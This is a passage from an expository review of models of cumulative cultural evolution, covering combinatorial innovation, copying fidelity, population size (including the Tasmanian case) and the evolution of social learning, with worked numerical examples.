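which becomes infinite at t = 1/(μN₀), a point that mathematicians call a singularity. When Solé and his coauthors fitted a similar curve to the later part of the US patent record, which ran to 2010, the singularity fell in 2027. Since nobody can file an infinite number of patents, something must slow the process down.

### What holds combination back

One limit on growth is the time people have to try out combinations. If the population in the example can test only 1,000 pairs per generation, it finds at most ten new traits each time. Growth becomes linear once there are about 45 traits, and after 27 generations the population has about 134 traits instead of a million.

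When only a small share of combinations is useful, the explosion is delayed but not prevented. If 0.1% of pairs are useful instead of 1%, it takes roughly ten times as long. The effect is larger if the useful share falls as the repertoire grows. If the share halves whenever the number of traits doubles, growth slows to exponential, and if it falls by three-quarters, growth is linear.

Old inventions also drop out of use. In one version of the model by Solé and colleagues, an invention's chance of contributing to a new one is inversely proportional to the number of inventions made since, raised to a power γ. At γ = 0.5, an invention from a hundred inventions ago is a tenth as likely to contribute as the latest one. A singularity occurs only if the average number of ingredients in an invention, k, is greater than 1/(1 − γ). With two ingredients, γ must be below 0.5, and with four, it must be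 below 0.75. If the chance falls exponentially instead, inventors can draw only on a limited set of recent inventions, and the early explosive growth gives way to linear growth.

Growth in the patent record has not followed a single law. Solé and colleagues found roughly exponential growth during the industrial revolution, slower growth for much of the twentieth century, and something close to the N² pattern only in recent decades. They warn that changes in patent-office policy also affect the numbers.

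*Innovation by Displacement* (2025) argues that combining existing ideas produces something different but not necessarily better, and that an idea built from very distant sources is especially unlikely to replace all of them.

### The adjacent possible

People can also combine more than two things at a time. The biologist Stuart Kauffman calls everything that lies one step away from what already exists the "adjacent possible". The space shuttle entered it only after people had laid the groundwork for rockets. *The TAP equation* (2022) gives the number of items M at the next step as

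Mₜ₊₁ = (1 − μ)Mₜ + α₂C(Mₜ, 2) + α₃C(Mₜ, 3) + …

Here μ is the share of items that disappear at each step, and C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of M. Ten items make 45 pairs and 120 triples. The coefficients α₂, α₃, … are the shares of those sets that yield something new, and they get smaller as the sets get larger because larger sets are harder to fit together. Economists have similar models. *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas* (2025) traces them to Martin Weitzman, who in 1998 treated new ideas as recombinations of old ones rather than as unpredictable shocks.

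*Dynamics of a birth–death process based on combinatorial innovation* analyzes a version that includes chance and lets single items inspire new ones too. With α = 0.01 and no losses, a population with n items gains new ones at a rate of 1.01ⁿ − 1 per unit of time. Starting from 10, the number of items reaches infinity after about 242 units on average. Growing from 10 items to 100 takes about 195 of those units, and growing from 100 to infinity takes the other 47.

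### Bursts and losses

The archaeological record is less smooth than these curves. Long static periods alternate with sudden gains, and some populations have lost whole sets of skills. In *Evolution in leaps*, Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman (2015) reproduce this pattern with a simulation that distinguishes rare inventions from the easier ones that follow them.

A "lucky leap", such as the fishing net, comes from a coincidence or a far-reaching analogy and does not depend on what people already know. It makes between 1 and 20 related tools possible, such as a weight to sink the net or a similar net for catching animals on land, and it may also combine with existing tools. In several simulations, 100 people made one leap every five time steps on average, and the related tools usually followed quickly. The repertoire therefore grew in bursts after leaps and stayed the same size between them.

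How fast the number of traits grows depends on which traits can combine. If a new leap can combine only with earlier leaps, the tenth adds at most nine combinations and the hundredth at most 99. Since leaps arrive at a constant rate, the total grows roughly with the square of time. If a new leap can also combine with every existing combination, it multiplies the repertoire by a roughly constant factor, and growth is exponential. Kolodny and his coauthors found even faster growth in some simulations where a combination could make a new cluster of tools possible.

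A tool is more likely to disappear when few people know it. Losses also come in clusters, because when a leap disappears, its related tools go too. People who still have nets will soon reinvent net weights if they lose them, but people who lose nets may wait a long time for another lucky leap. Under a wide range of settings, these losses made the repertoire level off at a size that depended on the population, even when tools could combine.

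Concentrating knowledge in a few people had an effect similar to shrinking the population. When 10 people out of 100 knew every tool and the rest knew half of them, the group had about as many tools as a group of fewer than 75 people who all knew every tool. Environmental changes also caused crashes, which were worst after long stable periods, when people had accumulated tools that worked in only one set of conditions.

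The simulation matches the archaeological record only qualitatively, and a change in climate or cognition could produce similar bursts. In a follow-up, *Game-Changing Innovations*, Kolodny and colleagues concede that clusters of related tools are less likely to explain the largest upheavals, and suggest that some innovations change the parameters of cultural evolution. *Greater than the sum of its parts* extends the simulation to several populations and finds that more contact between them can also cause a burst.

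### Why groups can be too well connected

Contact between populations helps because they have different things to combine, but people who share everything tend to become alike. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, tested this with 144 students playing a computer game in groups of six. Each student had 72 attempts to make a remedy for a virus by mixing three ingredients. Some mixtures unlocked better ingredients along two separate paths, and going past the third step on either path required third-step ingredients from both.

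In the 12 fully connected groups, all six players saw one another's results after every attempt. In the 12 partly connected groups, players worked in three isolated pairs for the first 36 attempts, and then individuals took turns visiting other pairs. Seven of the partly connected groups reached the third step on both paths and went on to combine the two, while none of the fully connected groups reached the third step on both. The fully connected groups did better at first but found their best remedies after only 35 attempts on average. Players usually adopted a better ingredient within two attempts of its discovery, so everyone in these groups soon followed whichever path first produced good results.

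The design guaranteed that variety would eventually be useful. It also made copying effortless, because players could look up how their contacts had made each new ingredient. Derex and Boyd acknowledge that small isolated groups outside the laboratory would lose more of what they know. They also discuss an experiment by Mason and Watts in which better-connected groups did better on a problem with many deceptive partial solutions. In that task, players could find any solution with a single lucky guess, whereas in the remedy game each step depended on earlier ones.

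Migliano, Battiston and colleagues (2020), in *Hunter-gatherer multilevel sociality accelerates cumulative cultural evolution*, ran a similar game as a simulation on the social networks of the Agta, hunter-gatherers in the Philippines. For a month, 53 adults in seven forest camps and 37 in three coastal camps wore sensors that recorded who came within three metres of whom. Simulated people then combined medicinal plants in pairs, and those who met often in real life worked together often. The table gives the average number of rounds before somebody combined the two lines of medicines:

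| Who receives each discovery | Forest camps | Coastal camps |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 509.5 | 698.7 |
| All direct contacts | 177.3 | 516.7 |
| Close kin only | 60.7 | 99.0 |

The final combination arrived sooner when people shared their discoveries less widely, because different families kept different lines going. Links between camps then brought the lines together. In the forest group, pairs from different camps made 31% of the discoveries at the first step but 48% of the final combinations. The simulation uses real networks with imaginary inventions, and it has the same built-in reward for keeping two lines apart. Migliano and colleagues also made every discovery pass automatically to those entitled to receive it, so nobody could fail to learn.

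Isolating groups does more harm when learning can fail. Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018), in *Divide and conquer*, simulated 600 people in 1, 5, 10 or 60 groups, with larger copying errors for more complex traits. When innovation did not depend on variety, a single group reached the highest complexity. When improving on a trait at complexity level 5 required 8 different traits, five groups did best, and when it required 13, ten groups did best. Sixty groups of ten people could not maintain complex traits. Too much travel between groups removed the benefit of dividing people, because everyone ended up with the same traits.

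In this model, a small rate of copying error could raise complexity. This happened in a single large group where innovation depended weakly on variety, because a learner who failed to acquire a trait fully could then innovate in a new direction. Perfect fidelity can therefore slow innovation in a population that has too little variety.

Variety has drawbacks even when nobody forgets anything. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* (Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues, 2022) models people who divide a fixed learning capacity b among M subjects. A specialist reaches skill level b in one subject and a generalist reaches only b/M in each, but specialists with no subject in common struggle to work together. Sharing also improves skill. In *Cultural selection shapes network structure*, simulated people with few contacts had many traits but little proficiency, and proficiency jumped when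 the average number of contacts reached about five.

Small refinements can also add up to large improvements in a population's technology. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2018) examines 14 years of competitions in which programmers copied from one another. Successful tweaks to the leading entry outnumbered successful leaps by 16 to 1. Entries became less varied over time, yet performance kept improving within each contest.

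### When problems change along with technologies

A new technology can also change what people want to do. Cars created a need for petrol stations and traffic lights. *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution* (Winters and Charbonneau, 2025) represents a society as two strings of zeros and ones, one for its technologies and one for its needs, problems and goals. The length of a string stands for complexity, and the match between the two strings determines how effective the technologies are. If the problems are 1011 and the technologies are 1001, three of the four digits match, so effectiveness, E, is 0.75.

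In each generation the society earns resources

R = Cₛ × E − Cₜ × (1 − E),

where Cₛ is the length of the problem string and Cₜ the length of the technology string. In the example, R is 4 × 0.75 − 4 × 0.25 = 2. When the strings are equally long, the society breaks even at an effectiveness of 0.5. Resources determine how many changes it can attempt, and each attempt deletes, flips or inserts one digit in either string. The society always adopts a change that improves the match. It adopts any other change with probability 1 − η if the change is to technologies and 1 − λ if it is to problems. High values of η and λ therefore mean strong selection, and low values mean random drift.

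Societies started with two digits in each string and a reserve of 100 units of resources. Winters and Charbonneau ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of η and λ, and the society ran out of resources in about 98% of all runs. Every society failed when both parameters were 0.01. When both were 0.99, societies survived longest on average, but most remained at about 11 digits because technologies and problems fitted each other too closely for either to change much. The most societies survived at η = 0.95 and λ = 0.80, where 11.4% lasted the full 10,000 generations.

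Open-ended growth, in which both strings keep getting longer, needed random changes to disturb the match and stronger selection to restore it. Because there are more ways to insert a digit than to delete or flip one, insertions are more likely to include an improvement. Longer, well-matched strings bring in more resources, which allow more attempts. In some runs, growth accelerated until the strings reached the limit of 10,000 digits. When technologies adapted to problems that changed almost at random, some societies survived, but growth was late, rare and slow.

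The 98% figure covers all the settings tried, including hopeless ones, so it does not estimate a real society's chance of failure. The model also assumes the benefit of complexity, with each extra digit in the problem string raising the maximum resources by one unit. Still, growth in the model can accelerate without the recombination that the counting argument relies on, since every change affects a single digit. Most of the simulated societies also collapse, even though inheritance never fails.

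### Does innovation have a threshold of its own?

The example that reached a million traits allowed the same pair of traits to yield new inventions repeatedly. Suppose instead that people try each pair only once and that 1% of pairs are useful. A new trait can pair with every existing one, so in a repertoire of fewer than 100 traits it leads to less than one further trait on average, and growth eventually stops unless the repertoire passes 100. A population that starts with 40 traits ends up with about 55. One that starts with 60 has enough untried pairs to pass 100, and its growth never stops. Once the initial pairs have been tried, growth continues only if the useful share of pairs times the number of traits exceeds 1. This resembles the condition pn > 1 for a single trait to survive, but it does not involve fidelity.

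Fidelity matters again once traits can disappear. *Dynamics of a birth–death process based on combinatorial innovation* proves that, with losses, the number of items eventually either explodes or falls to zero. If each item in the example with α = 0.01 disappears at a rate of 0.02 per unit of time, gains exceed losses only above about 127 items, so a population with 100 will very probably lose them all. If better copying cuts the loss rate to 0.015, this threshold falls to about 78 items, and the same population's repertoire will very probably explode. Innovation can thus have its own threshold in repertoire size, which depends partly on fidelity.

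*A Bayesian approach to technological emergence, climate variability, and demographic stability* (2026) proposes a threshold that depends on both population and the diversity of ideas. Above this threshold, the model predicts that inventions cluster where climate and population are stable and are more scattered where they are not.

It is hard to tell which side of such a threshold any real population is on. According to *The origins of human cumulative culture*, the chimpanzees of the Taï forest have 16 tools, while the Hadza of Tanzania, who have the simplest repertoire among living hunter-gatherers, have 39. If each population tried every pair of tools once, its repertoire would keep growing only if a new tool combined usefully with more than 1 in 16 existing tools for the chimpanzees, or more than 1 in 39 for the Hadza. The true shares are unknown, partly because failed combinations leave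 few traces. Tools are also only part of what either population knows.

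## How do copying errors and population size limit complexity?

Kempe and colleagues showed in a level-by-level simulation that complex traits are harder to pass on than simple ones. If a learner copies each part correctly with probability q, independently of the others, the whole trait is copied correctly with probability qᵃ, where a is the number of parts. Even at q = 0.99, a hundred-part trait is copied correctly only 37% of the time.

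A population can keep complex traits by copying them more accurately or by having enough members that someone is likely to learn each trait well.

### The glass ceiling

The main model of the first possibility comes from research on the origin of life. In 1977, Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster studied how much information early genetic molecules could preserve without the machinery that modern cells use to correct copying errors. In *Paleolithic Punctuations and Equilibria*, Andersson (2011) applied their model to Stone Age technology.

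A string of zeros and ones represents what somebody has to remember in order to do something, such as make a hand axe. A string of zeros works, and a single 1 anywhere spoils it. People copy a working string A times as often as a spoiled one. For every copy that a spoiled string leaves, a working string therefore leaves A copies, of which a share qᵃ still work. Working strings last only if

A × qᵃ > 1, or equivalently a < −ln A / ln q.

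With a twofold advantage, the limit is about 69 components at q = 0.99 and 693 at q = 0.999. Andersson calls this limit a glass ceiling because people under it might keep inventing things without knowing that earlier generations had repeatedly invented and lost the same things.

The ceiling is roughly proportional to 1/(1 − q), so a tenfold cut in errors raises it about tenfold. A larger advantage helps much less. At q = 0.99, increasing the advantage from twofold to tenfold raises the ceiling only from 69 to 229 components. The ceiling rises smoothly with fidelity, but any single trait has a strict threshold. For example, a hundred-component trait with a twofold advantage disappears at a fidelity of 0.992 and persists at 0.994.

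Each round of copying in the model lasts about 150 years, so the fidelity q covers everything that happens to a component over roughly six generations, not a single lesson. A fidelity of 0.99 per round means about 0.998 per generation. The ceiling applies only to knowledge that people must get from somebody who already has it, not to what they can work out from a finished tool.

In a second version of the model, strings can grow, and longer working strings have a larger advantage. If the advantage is proportional to length, a string's success depends on a × qᵃ, which is highest at about 100 components when q = 0.99 and 1,000 when q = 0.999. In Andersson's simulations of 10,000 strings, lengths settled close to these values. Changing how often people invented new components made no difference, as long as they invented some. Andersson also concludes that the strength of selection hardly matters.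 That is true if every string's advantage doubles, but by the same calculation, the ceiling is twice as high if the advantage grows with the square of length.

People can fit more technology under a given ceiling by organising what they know. Eight tools that each take four separate steps require knowledge of 32 steps, but 16 can be enough if the tools share their early steps. Andersson proposes the ceiling as one reason stone tools changed so little for long periods.

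Complexity can grow without limit only if it also improves copying fidelity, for example through better language or teaching. Suppose a population at its ceiling of 69 components halves its errors, raising the ceiling to 138. If each doubling of complexity then cuts errors by a further quarter, the population reaches about 226 components and stops. Runaway growth begins only if each doubling more than halves the errors. Early life faced a severe version of this problem. According to *Fidelity and the Emergence of Stable and Cumulative Sociotechnical Systems* (Andersson, 2013), RNA can retain only about 100 base pairs without error-correcting enzymes, but encoding such an enzyme takes substantially more.

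### Accurate copying does not guarantee stability

The 2013 paper also models learning within a single group, typically of 100 people. Each learner picks a demonstrator, usually someone with a more complex version of the trait, and learns either all of that version or none of it. Successful learners occasionally add or drop a component.

In these simulations, the group eventually loses the trait. Learners try to copy complex versions even when hardly any of them succeed. At a fidelity of 0.95 per component, 36% of learners acquire a 20-component trait, but fewer than 2% acquire an 80-component one. As versions become more complex, fewer people have a working one to demonstrate, until by chance nobody does. Higher fidelity raises the limit on complexity, but the trait then becomes more complex until it exceeds the new limit too. Stronger selection for complexity makes these losses more frequent.

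Andersson found that partial learning could stabilise the trait, even if only 5% of failed learners picked up a simpler version that still worked. Teaching can have this effect when it moves from easy tasks to hard ones, as apprenticeships often do. A group of ten needed partial learning much more often. Beyond very small groups, extra people made crashes rarer but barely raised the trait's complexity.

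The model is harsher than most real learning because a learner who fails at a difficult version never gets to try an easier one. But collapse is possible even when nobody makes copying errors. Wakano, Ohtsuki and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving genealogies in cultural evolution*, model a fixed number of people who invent traits at a constant rate and sometimes learn everything that a randomly chosen person knows. Traits disappear only when the people who know them die. The number of traits rises steadily and then, at unpredictable moments, falls almost to zero. Because learners take on a demonstrator's whole repertoire, exactly the same people end up knowing each of the older traits. If all of those people die before anyone learns from them, the traits vanish together. Wakano and colleagues describe this all-or-nothing learning as unrealistic and adopt it for mathematical convenience.

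### How a large population can outrun copying errors

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, models the second possibility, that a large population can make up for poor copying. Suppose everyone in a population makes arrows, and z measures how straight a person's arrows are. Each member of a new generation copies the best arrow-maker of the previous one. Most do worse than the person they copied, but a few do better through luck or experiment.

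Henrich assumes that the learners' results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. The most common result is α below the demonstrator's skill, and β measures the spread of the results. Skills that are harder to learn have a larger α. The mean result is 0.577β above the most common one, and the best of N results is, on average, β ln N above the mean.

The change in mean skill per generation follows in three steps. Learners start from a demonstrator who is β ln N better than the current mean. Copying then costs them α, and the long upper tail gives back 0.577β. Mean skill therefore changes by

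Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

Skill improves if this is positive and decays if it is negative. Setting it to zero gives the critical population size:

N = e^(α/β − 0.577).

Mean skill holds steady in a population of about 616 people when α/β is 7 and about 1,674 when it is 8. With α = 7 and β = 1, mean skill rises by about 0.5 per generation in a population of 1,000 and falls by about 0.7 in a population of 300. Other researchers call this the treadmill model because a population has to keep producing improvements just to maintain its mean skill.

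Better copying can make up for a much smaller population. Reducing α/β from 8 to 7 has the same effect as making the population 2.7 times larger. More variation also helps, because the next generation copies only the best result. If α is 8 and β doubles from 1 to 2, the critical population falls from 1,674 to 31.

These results depend on learners finding the best person to copy. If they copied somebody at random, mean skill would change by −α + 0.577β, regardless of population size. In *The Evolution of Cultural Complexity*, a review of the debate, Andersson and Read (2016) point out that in a population of thousands, a single expert would have to train the whole next generation. They report that the philosopher Krist Vaesen replaced the Gumbel distribution with a normal one and found the same general pattern, although skill gains depended heavily on learners choosing skilled demonstrators.

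Andersson and Read also point out that the equation describes how well people perform a skill of fixed difficulty, not how complex their technology is. Henrich connects the two informally. When a population shrinks, the skills with the highest α start to decay, and people give them up once they become useless, so a culture loses its hardest skills first. But a decaying skill might also become easier to learn and survive in a simpler form.

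The argument also assumes that a culture's skills are close to the limit of what its population can sustain. If 20 people were enough to maintain every skill, a fall in population from 20,000 to 5,000 would not cause any to be lost. Andersson and Read think this is true of hunter-gatherers, because they live in groups of tens of people and each group needs all the skills it relies on. Henrich's critical population sizes may also be too high, since Kobayashi and Aoki found that much smaller populations suffice when generations overlap, so that learners can copy people of several ages.

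### The Tasmanian case

Henrich developed the model to explain why the Tasmanian toolkit was so small. People walked to Tasmania from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians' toolkit had only about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and many kinds of net.

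Some of the difference seems to reflect losses. At Rocky Cape, the ratio of stone tools to bone tools rose from three to one 7,000 years ago to fifteen to one 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear from the record about 3,500 years ago, and fish bones at around the same time. Henrich argues that rising seas cut Tasmanians off from a much larger pool of learners, leaving them too few to sustain the more difficult skills, although they kept the simpler ones and even improved some of their stone tools.

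Critics dispute both the losses and the fall in population. Andersson and Read argue that bone points are the only tools that Tasmanians demonstrably lost. These points were easy to make and simpler than stone tools that Tasmanians kept making. They come almost entirely from very cold periods, when people may have used them to make clothing, so a warmer climate could explain why they disappeared. Henrich reports that the quality of bone tools declined before they vanished, as the model predicts, but Andersson and Read find no evidence of this.

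The fish bones are ambiguous too. Andersson and Read argue that Tasmanians already had plenty of protein but were short of carbohydrates, so lean fish may not have been worth catching. Another researcher has suggested that the bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals. Henrich answers that seal bones continue in the record after fish bones stop. He adds that it would be just as puzzling if Tasmanians had never fished, because other foragers on cool coasts depend on fish.

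In a comment published with the review, Vaesen questions whether the pool of learners shrank at all. Archaeologists have found no Tasmanian stone at mainland sites from before the flooding, which suggests that the two populations may already have had little contact.

The strongest objection is that the bone points were simple, because the model predicts that the hardest skills should be lost first. The contrast with the mainland is better evidence that population size matters in some way. But mainland Australians may have invented many of their extra tools after the separation, in which case the contrast would reflect more invention by a larger population rather than a loss of skill in Tasmania.

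### Do larger populations have more complex tools?

Powell, Shennan and Thomas (2009) extended Henrich's model to many small groups that exchange migrants. In their simulations, increasing migration had much the same effect as increasing group size. They proposed that the burst of new technology and art in Europe around 40,000 BC reflected denser populations and didn't require a change in cognitive abilities.

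Vaesen compared Powell and colleagues' population estimates with the dates when modern behaviour appeared and found several mismatches. In sub-Saharan Africa, the population grew steadily from about 160,000 years ago, but modern behaviour appeared only 90,000 to 75,000 years ago and then disappeared for tens of thousands of years while growth continued. In Australia, modern behaviour appeared more than 20,000 years after the main increase in population. Powell and colleagues replied that some mismatches might come from imprecise genetic estimates. Vaesen found that newer estimates removed some mismatches but created others. In Europe, for instance, modern behaviour would have arrived when the population was at its lowest.

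Studies of recent hunter-gatherers provide a more direct test. The anthropologist Wendell Oswalt measured the complexity of their tools by counting working parts. Analyses of these data by Read, Mark Collard and others found no relationship between tool complexity and either population size or density. Read instead attributed over 95% of the variation to the risk of failing to get food and to how often groups moved.

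Supporters of the treadmill model object that complexity depends on the number of people who learn from one another, which a census may not capture. Collard and colleagues therefore added more societies and used measures closer to the number of people who interact, but still found no relationship with complexity. The pattern differs among herders and small-scale farmers, perhaps because trade and specialised crafts affect how their skills spread.

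Kline and Boyd (2010) tried to address the problem of contact by studying fishing societies on Pacific islands, where they could at least classify how much contact each had with others. The link between contact and the variety of fishing tools was in the predicted direction but fell just short of statistical significance. Read argued that the link depended on Hawaii, which was an outlier and relied on fish farming.

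The model predicts that population size has only a small effect, so the absence of a correlation is weaker evidence against the model than it may seem. The hardest skill that a population can sustain has α/β = 0.577 + ln N, which is 5.2 for 100 people and 9.8 for 10,000. A hundredfold larger population can therefore sustain skills less than twice as hard, a difference that climate or diet could easily hide. Population size is also unlikely to explain very large differences in technology, for the same reason.

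The Inuit are a stronger counterexample. According to *Fidelity and the Speed of the Treadmill*, the roughly 400 Angmaksalik of eastern Greenland made a harpoon with 36 parts. All of Greenland had only about 6,000 Inuit, fewer than Henrich thought the Tasmanians would have needed to keep making one-part bone points. Nobody has measured α or β for these skills, so the model could fit either case alone. But it could fit both only if the harpoon were easier to learn than the bone point. Andersson and Read report that Henrich now attributes the complexity of Inuit tools to the environment rather than the treadmill.

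### Group size in the laboratory

Experimenters can vary group size directly, though only over a small range. Derex, Beugin and colleagues (2013) asked participants to draw either an arrowhead or a fishing net. The net was more complicated and could earn a higher score, but the arrowhead was safer. Participants were in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 and could see results from earlier rounds. Larger groups were more likely to keep the net, and also to keep both designs.

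Andersson and Read replied that this could happen without anyone learning from anyone else. If each person has a 10% chance of drawing the net well, at least one person does so in 19% of pairs and 81% of groups of 16. They calculated that chance alone should have produced a stronger effect than the one observed. Derex and his coauthors answered that they expected group size to affect culture mainly through this kind of chance. That is a reasonable defence of group size, but it doesn't support Henrich's model, in which the best performer has to pass the skill on. Overall performance was also lower in groups of 16 than in groups of 8.

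Kempe and Mesoudi (2014) compared chains with one participant per generation to chains with three, and the groups of three did better after several generations. This result and the image-editing and knot experiments by Muthukrishna and colleagues suggest that a few extra demonstrators often help. But all of these groups were far smaller than the critical populations in Henrich's examples, so none of the experiments tests whether a thousand learners do better than a hundred.

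### Combining fidelity and population size

Henrich's model holds the difficulty of a skill constant, and the original glass-ceiling model leaves out population size. In *Fidelity and the Speed of the Treadmill*, Andersson and Törnberg combine the two. Learners' results vary, so a larger group produces better ones, but the average loss grows with complexity. A learner whose demonstrator's version has complexity a ends up, on average, with a version of complexity

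a − (q⁻ᵃ − 1),

and individual results vary around this average with a standard deviation of 1. At a fidelity of 0.95, the average loss is about 0.7 when the demonstrator's version has complexity 10, 1.8 when it has 20 and 6.8 when it has 40.

A simplified version is easy to solve by hand. If every learner has the same fidelity and copies the best person, complexity stops rising when the average loss equals the lead that the best of N people has over the average. The table shows roughly how complex the best person's version becomes:

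| People | Fidelity of 0.95 | Fidelity of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 45 |
| 10 | 18 | 93 |
| 100 | 24 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 28 | 144 |

Going from ten people to a thousand raises complexity by about half, while cutting errors from 5% to 1% raises it fivefold.

Andersson and Törnberg's full simulations, with up to 512 people, show the same pattern. Population size strongly limits complexity in groups of up to 10 or 20 people but has little effect beyond a few tens. The effect fades at even smaller sizes when learners are less strict about choosing skilled demonstrators. These results differ from Henrich's partly because Andersson and Törnberg use a normal distribution instead of a Gumbel distribution. Exceptional learners are rarer in a normal distribution, so extra people add less.

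The simulations resemble the results of the arrowhead and net experiment, where performance also levelled off at around ten people. This support is modest because the experiment tested only four group sizes and Andersson and Törnberg rescaled its scores to fit on the same graph. They suggest that population size may have mattered more early in human evolution than it does among recent hunter-gatherers. Some researchers estimate that Neanderthals travelled in groups of about ten, but this is controversial.

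### When there is too much to learn

Complexity can also stop growing because learners run out of time. In *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, Mesoudi modifies Henrich's equation so that the loss grows with the skill already accumulated. If the loss is proportional to mean skill, the equation becomes

Δz̄ = −αz̄ + β(0.577 + ln N),

and skill levels off at β(0.577 + ln N)/α. With α = 0.1 and β = 1, it reaches about 52 in a population of 100 and 75 in a population of 1,000. This removes the critical population size. A small population settles at a lower level instead of losing the skill, and a large one no longer improves for ever.

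Andersson and Read object that Mesoudi treats skill as complexity. A person who makes straighter arrows doesn't necessarily have more to teach, and greater skill can save effort by reducing mistakes. The objection does not apply to Mesoudi's second model, in which simulated people learn a sequence of discrete traits in order. Each person has a fixed amount of effort and can innovate only with what remains after copying earlier discoveries.

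Suppose a person has 100 units of effort in a lifetime, copying a level takes 5 units, and discovering a new one takes 20. Progress stops at level 17, because copying 17 levels leaves only 15 units. If better teaching halves the effort of copying, progress stops at level 33 instead.

Mathematics seems to fit this description. British children learn arithmetic at 5 to 7, algebra at 11 to 14 and calculus at 16 to 18, which is also the order in which people invented them. Even master's students learn nothing that mathematicians discovered after about 1900. Mesoudi also cites a study of Nobel laureates and notable inventors by the economist Benjamin Jones. The age at which they were most likely to make a major contribution rose from about 32 in 1900 to 38 in 2000 because their training took longer.

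These figures show that individuals need longer to reach the frontier, but not that a population's knowledge is close to a limit. Mesoudi's simulated people all have to learn the same sequence from the beginning. Real scientists can specialise, so a field can keep growing after it becomes too large for one person to learn.

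## Why would natural selection favour accurate copying?

The models so far take fidelity as given and describe how it affects culture. But accurate copying has disadvantages. It may require extra brain tissue, which uses a lot of energy, and an animal cannot look for food while it is watching others. Natural selection favours such an ability only if it helps the individuals who have it, regardless of how it might eventually affect their descendants' culture. Boyd and Richerson pointed out that an animal born with a talent for copying, in a population that knows little worth copying, has these disadvantages and gains almost nothing from the talent.

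### The fitness valley

Their first model concerns a skill, such as cracking a hard nut, that raises an individual's fitness (its expected number of surviving offspring) by D. Anyone who tries to discover the skill alone succeeds with probability δ. A copier first watches n randomly chosen members of the previous generation and acquires the skill if at least one of them has it. Otherwise, the copier tries to discover it alone. In each generation, the environment changes with probability γ, which makes the old skill useless. The ability to copy reduces fitness by K, whether or not it is useful.

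If copying takes as much effort as discovery, a rare copier does better than everyone else when

(1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ) × (1 − γ) × (1 − δ)D > K.

The first factor is the chance that at least one demonstrator has discovered the skill, the second is the chance that the skill still works, and the third is what the copier gains, allowing for the chance that it would have discovered the skill anyway. Suppose 10% of individuals can discover the skill, the environment changes once in a hundred generations, and each copier watches one demonstrator. The left side is then 0.089D, so the ability to copy can spread only if it reduces fitness by less than about 9% of what the skill adds.

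In a population of copiers, the skill becomes more common over the generations until a demonstrator has it about 92% of the time. Selection then favours copying as long as the ability to copy lowers fitness by less than 82% of the amount the skill raises it. An ability that lowers fitness by between 9% and 82% of that amount would persist if everybody had it, but it cannot spread when it is rare. Boyd and Richerson call this an "adaptive valley", and others call it a fitness valley, because the population would have to pass through lower fitness to reach higher fitness.

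The valley is wider when copying carries a larger fitness penalty. With a penalty of 10% of the skill's value, selection favours copying once 12% of the population are copiers. This threshold rises to 62% with a penalty of 20%, and to 79% with a penalty of 30%.

The same algebra applies if everyone copies imperfectly. Suppose the fitness lost to copying is proportional to fidelity and equals 30% of the skill's value when copying is perfect. Selection then favours more accurate copying if fidelity is already above 0.79, and less accurate copying if it is below. A better copier benefits only when demonstrators have the skill, which depends on how well earlier generations copied.

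Watching more demonstrators narrows the valley. With four demonstrators instead of one, a rare copier has a 34% chance of seeing somebody skilled, and the ability can spread at a cost of up to 31%. Boyd and Richerson compared rare and common copiers only for a single demonstrator, because the mathematics is much harder for several, so their comparison may exaggerate the barrier for sociable species.

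An individual could discover the skill in this model alone, so Boyd and Richerson added a second model in which behaviour can improve gradually. Each individual moves a short way from a starting point towards the best behaviour, and a copier starts closer to where a demonstrator finished. A rare copier inherits at most one generation's progress, while copiers in a population where copying is common inherit the progress of many generations. Selection therefore still acts against copying when it is rare, even though the benefits once it is common are larger than in the first model.

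Local enhancement avoids the valley because it demands little of animals and helps them learn things they could learn anyway. This could explain why simple traditions are common and cumulative culture is rare. In *The evolution of social learning mechanisms and cultural phenomena in group foragers*, van der Post, Franz and Laland (2017) simulated foragers whose learning habits evolved. Local enhancement was enough to give groups different traditions, but skills accumulated over generations only when foragers learned by observing how others handled food. This result follows partly from the model's design, since observation was the only kind of social learning that raised skill directly.

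### Ways across

Boyd and Richerson suggested that copying began as a side effect of some other adaptation. One candidate is theory of mind, the ability to understand that others have their own beliefs and goals. It may have evolved because it helped individuals predict what members of their group would do, and only later allowed them to learn by observation. In that case, the ability could have evolved even if the benefits of early copying were too small on their own for selection to favour it.

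Choosing the right demonstrators can also help. In *A demographic theory of similarity-biased social learning*, Pérez Velilla and Smaldino (2026) model learners who prefer demonstrators with a visible marker, such as belonging to the same age group, because people of the same age tend to face the same problems. Let L be the disadvantage of copying somebody at random rather than learning alone, and B the gain from choosing well. If B is at least as large as L, copying spreads from the start. If not, the share of learning that is social must first exceed

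(L − B)/(L + B).

With L at 0.10, this share is 33% when B is 0.05 and 11% when B is 0.08. The model does not explain how a population would reach that share, but Pérez Velilla and Smaldino suggest migration, a chance disturbance or a gradual change in the cost of copying as possible causes.

### When brains, groups and knowledge evolve together

The simulation in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* lets several traits evolve at once. It starts with 50 groups of ten individuals with small brains and no knowledge. Offspring inherit their parent's brain size, with occasional mutations. They also inherit how often they learn from others rather than alone, how often they learn from adults other than their parent, and how well they pick out the knowledgeable ones.

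Larger brains can hold more knowledge but increase the risk of death if they are empty. An individual with an empty brain of size 50 has a 25% chance of dying before it reproduces. Filling that brain with knowledge reduces the risk to about 9% in a moderately rich environment. Knowledge also allows groups to grow, and larger groups have more knowledge to copy. This favours social learning and a longer period of learning before adulthood, which lead to more knowledge and still larger brains.

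Fidelity here means the average share of a demonstrator's knowledge that a learner acquires, not the chance that a single attempt at copying succeeds. As in Henrich's model, knowledge can accumulate even though the average learner acquires only part of what the demonstrator knows, because others can choose to copy the best learners.

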